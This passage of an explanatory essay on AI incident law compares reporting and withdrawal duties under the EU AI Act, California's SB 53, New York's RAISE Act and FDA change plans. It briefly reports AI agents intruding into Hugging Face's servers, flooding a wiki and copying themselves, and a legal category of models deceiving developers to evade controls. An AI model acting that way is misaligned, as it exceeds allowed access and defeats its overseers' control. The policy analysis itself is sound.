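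The delay was also an easier decision than a recall. No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, and people could still use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave up revenue and some of its competitive position, but the public lost nothing it already had. By the calculation above, the benefit lost by waiting was small, so even a modest suspicion justified the delay.

The closest thing to a written rule for products already in use is a proposal that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after Fable 5's suspension. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon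 as it confirms the severity. The proposal does not set a score at which a company would take the model offline.

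## What the law requires, and how its deadlines compare

Company policies seldom specify when to take a faulty product offline, and the law is only slightly more precise. It may require a company to report an incident, correct or withdraw the system, or control how the system learns after release. A company could report a harmful system on time and still leave it running. The duties also cover different products and apply from different dates, though people often confuse them.

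The most comprehensive set of rules is the European Union's AI Act, which covers companies anywhere in the world that offer AI in the EU. It has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help manage critical infrastructure or serve as a safety component in a medical device, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to the most capable ones, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

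### When a company must report

Article 73 of the Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
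- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the harm. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, also sets a maximum of 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states). The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

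These limits run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident or, in some cases, the day its customer does. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a customer that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours has to make the report itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

Article 73's starting date is less clear. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. But the delay covers only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in the ninth. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* therefore both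 give 2 August 2026 as its starting date.

A provider could dispute that date, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also reproduces an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed chapter takes effect, unless their design changes significantly after that. Read literally, this could exempt many of today's products from reporting as well.

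Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's code of practice defines "undue delay" with specific time limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and other limits for other harms. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

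In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later, allows 72 hours to report an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York adopted California's definition of an incident after dropping an earlier one that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

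| Rule | What it covers | Time limit | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 August 2026, though a provider could dispute this |
| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | The same models, if the provider has signed | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, other limits for other harms | Published July 2025 |
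| California, SB 53 | The most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The most advanced models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The fixed limits all start when somebody learns of the incident, not when the harm begins, so the time taken to detect it doesn't count against a company. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have started in August, when OpenAI learned of the intrusion, rather than on 18 June, when it happened.

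### Would posts like Tay's count?

Microsoft would probably not have to report Tay under any of these rules. A chatbot for casual conversation is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply however offensive its posts were. California's definition wouldn't cover them either. It requires one of the following:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
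- harm from a catastrophic risk, which Zhang and colleagues take to mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage
- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

If similar posts came from one of today's leading general-purpose models, the EU's fundamental-rights category would be the most likely ground for a report. But the posts would have to lead to a breach of an EU obligation, and a company could argue that an insult, even a racist one, breaches none. Serious harm to health could be another ground if a chatbot joins in harassing a particular person, as Tay did with Zoë Quinn. The company would then have to judge whether the chatbot's posts had probably caused serious harm, which is difficult when many other people are harassing the same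 person.

Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 raise the same questions, but they came 25 days before the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models began. The sexual deepfakes of January 2026 are more likely to qualify for a report because they had identifiable victims, some of them minors.

The AI Act's definition also leaves out near misses. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May 2026, they had not yet seriously harmed anyone outside the company, so there was probably nothing to report, even though a warning would have been most useful then. California's fourth category can cover an event before anyone is hurt, but only if a model used deception outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. It may not cover an agent that openly exploits a configuration error.

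The code of practice goes further by requiring its signatories to reassess their safety frameworks when near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Signatories don't have to report the near misses themselves.

Companies sometimes report more than the definitions seem to require. On 7 September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the German wiki that its agents had filled with pages. Hennis, whose firm sells compliance training, finds it hard to fit the case into the legal definition, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. Under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which he thinks makes it easier to report doubtful cases. OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny by then, so a less prominent company might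 not report a similar case. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the report arrived, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed it promptly.

OpenAI also told the Commission about the Hugging Face intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI was required to report it, but that similar incidents may not be reportable in future. The Act's scope may leave one such gap, because it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the intrusion, was already on the market. If only OpenAI's unreleased research model had taken part, the company would have had a better argument for not reporting. However, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator could reasonably say that agents inside another company's servers are operating in those conditions.

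### Deadlines in days, incidents in hours

Tay and Grok each posted abuse for about 16 hours. A 15-day limit is more than 22 times as long, and even California's 24-hour limit would allow a report after such an incident had ended. OpenAI recognised its involvement in the Hugging Face case on 20 July, so the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have allowed a report as late as 25 July, 12 days after the last theft.

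For high-risk systems, the authority then has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. If the provider and the authority both used all their time, the process could take nine days in the most urgent category and 22 days in the ordinary one.

One reply is that these rules exist for learning and oversight and that containment is the company's job, which is mostly right. No regulator could have found the instructions that made Grok abusive faster than xAI's engineers did, and requiring a full report within an hour would take people away from the repair. Article 73 also fits this reading, since it puts the detailed investigation after the report. Longer deadlines should produce better explanations too. xAI needed three days to work out what had gone wrong with Grok, and on the first afternoon it could have reported little more than that something was wrong with its replies.

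The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early and enabling quick action among the aims of reporting. An early report could shorten an incident when the victim and the developer hold different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had attacked it, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. A shared channel that matched victims' reports with developers' logs might have saved some of that time. The present rules would not have done so, because the duty to report fell on OpenAI, which didn't yet know it had anything to report.

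### When a company must correct or withdraw a system

Article 20 of the AI Act comes closest to a duty to contain. A provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 20* page. The provider must also notify the businesses that distribute and use the system.

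The phrase "have reason to consider" makes this duty stricter than the reporting rules in one respect. The reporting deadline starts when the provider actually becomes aware of the problem, but the duty to correct can begin when the evidence should have made the problem clear. If a hospital's triage system starts ranking some patients too low and an on-call engineer dismisses three accurate warnings, the provider may already be late in correcting the fault, even if nobody in charge has recognised it.

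In other respects the duty is weaker than it sounds. It applies only when a system breaks the Act's requirements, and a system can comply with them and still hurt someone. The Act also doesn't define "immediately" in hours or days. The duty was also postponed, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. If reporting did begin in August 2026, the duty to report came 16 to 24 months before the main duty to withdraw. Article 73 partly fills the gap by requiring corrective action after a report, and general product-safety law still applies.

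Under the Act, a withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall means that a system customers already have is returned, taken out of service or disabled. Amazon's removal of AI toys from sale resembled a withdrawal, and cutting off the chatbots in toys already sold would have been closer to a recall.

The Commission holds the power to force corrections to general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has allowed it to request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. The Commission doesn't appear to have used these powers to take any model off the market. In September 2026 it was still examining OpenAI's report on the wiki and had announced no enforcement step.

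Governments have acted faster by other means, such as the US order on Fable 5 and Malaysia's block on Grok, but nobody has yet tested how fast the Commission can use its powers.

Repair can also conflict with the duty to preserve evidence. Until a provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 forbids it to investigate a serious incident by altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The ban covers investigations, so it doesn't clearly prohibit an emergency rollback. A careful provider would save a copy of the faulty version before restoring an older one, then experiment on the copy. Saving the copy is urgent with live learning, because the next scheduled update could overwrite the evidence within hours.

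### Rules for systems that keep learning

The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers systems that adapt after deployment. For high-risk systems that keep learning, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation, which the Act calls feedback loops. Kongsilp's customer-service agents, which retrained each night on conversations that had only seemed to go well, are a simple example. But Article 15 is among the postponed provisions, and neither Composer nor an ordinary chatbot would normally count as high-risk.

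The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat its pre-sale assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or a change that alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, a system can continue to learn without a new assessment as long as it stays within changes that the provider specified and documented in advance.

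The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same idea to medical devices and calls it a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the planned changes, their risks and benefits, and the data and tests the manufacturer will use for each change. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one.

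Suppose a device detects 94% of melanomas in photographs of skin when the FDA authorises it. The plan allows retraining on new photographs from the same types of camera if the device still detects at least 92% on a fixed test. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that scores 93%, but not one that scores 91%. It also can't offer the device for a different disease, however well the device performs, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

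A fixed minimum limits the slow decline that Feng and colleagues call bio-creep. If each update lost 0.2 points, the manufacturer could release ten before reaching 92%, and the eleventh would fail. But at Cursor's pace, ten updates would take about two days, so performance could fall to the minimum before anyone reviewed the trend. The minimum also applies only to what the test measures. A device could keep its overall score while getting worse for patients with darker skin, unless the plan set a separate minimum for them.

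Such a plan would be harder to apply to a chatbot because people use chatbots for almost anything. The plan could allow a company to adjust the weights within fixed limits but require approval before it changed the reward signal or gave the system new tools. That would prevent some dangerous changes, but it could delay repairs. Cursor fixed Composer's excessive questions by changing the reward, and waiting weeks for approval would have kept the faulty reward in use or stopped the learning. A sensible plan would let the company pause learning and restore an approved checkpoint at any time, and require review only before learning resumed.

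### Proposals for a faster public response

Zhang and colleagues propose covering AI risks under China's existing emergency system, which has four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines from September 2025 divide generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automated real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

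Zhang and colleagues mainly recommend that developers commit in advance to safety measures for each level of dangerous capability. This is mostly prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and it is aimed at catastrophes rather than abusive posts. They also suggest some measures for responding to an emergency. Companies would set up dedicated channels to government and vet outside experts beforehand, then call on those experts and restrict access to the model responsible when an emergency occurred. Firms that rent out computing power could cut off a model that was copying itself. Regular exercises based on past incidents would keep staff familiar with the procedure, which might help an on-call employee recognise an alert like OpenAI's on 27 June.

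*AI Security Priorities* gives some support for this kind of preparation. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields helped rank possible projects for the paper. Information and incident sharing came second for importance, and shared frameworks and playbooks for incident response came third for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects expert opinion, not measured reductions in response time, and the paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that other high-risk industries systematically track near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

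Faster reporting would still miss some incidents if the rules covered only those caused by one faulty system. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that a single system causes a single failure. It argues that the guidance should recognise harm that arises when systems react to one another. Its example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs wiped out nearly a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. A report due in two days, or even in one hour, could not have stopped it. American regulators responded by requiring exchanges to pause trading automatically in any major share whose price moved beyond preset limits.
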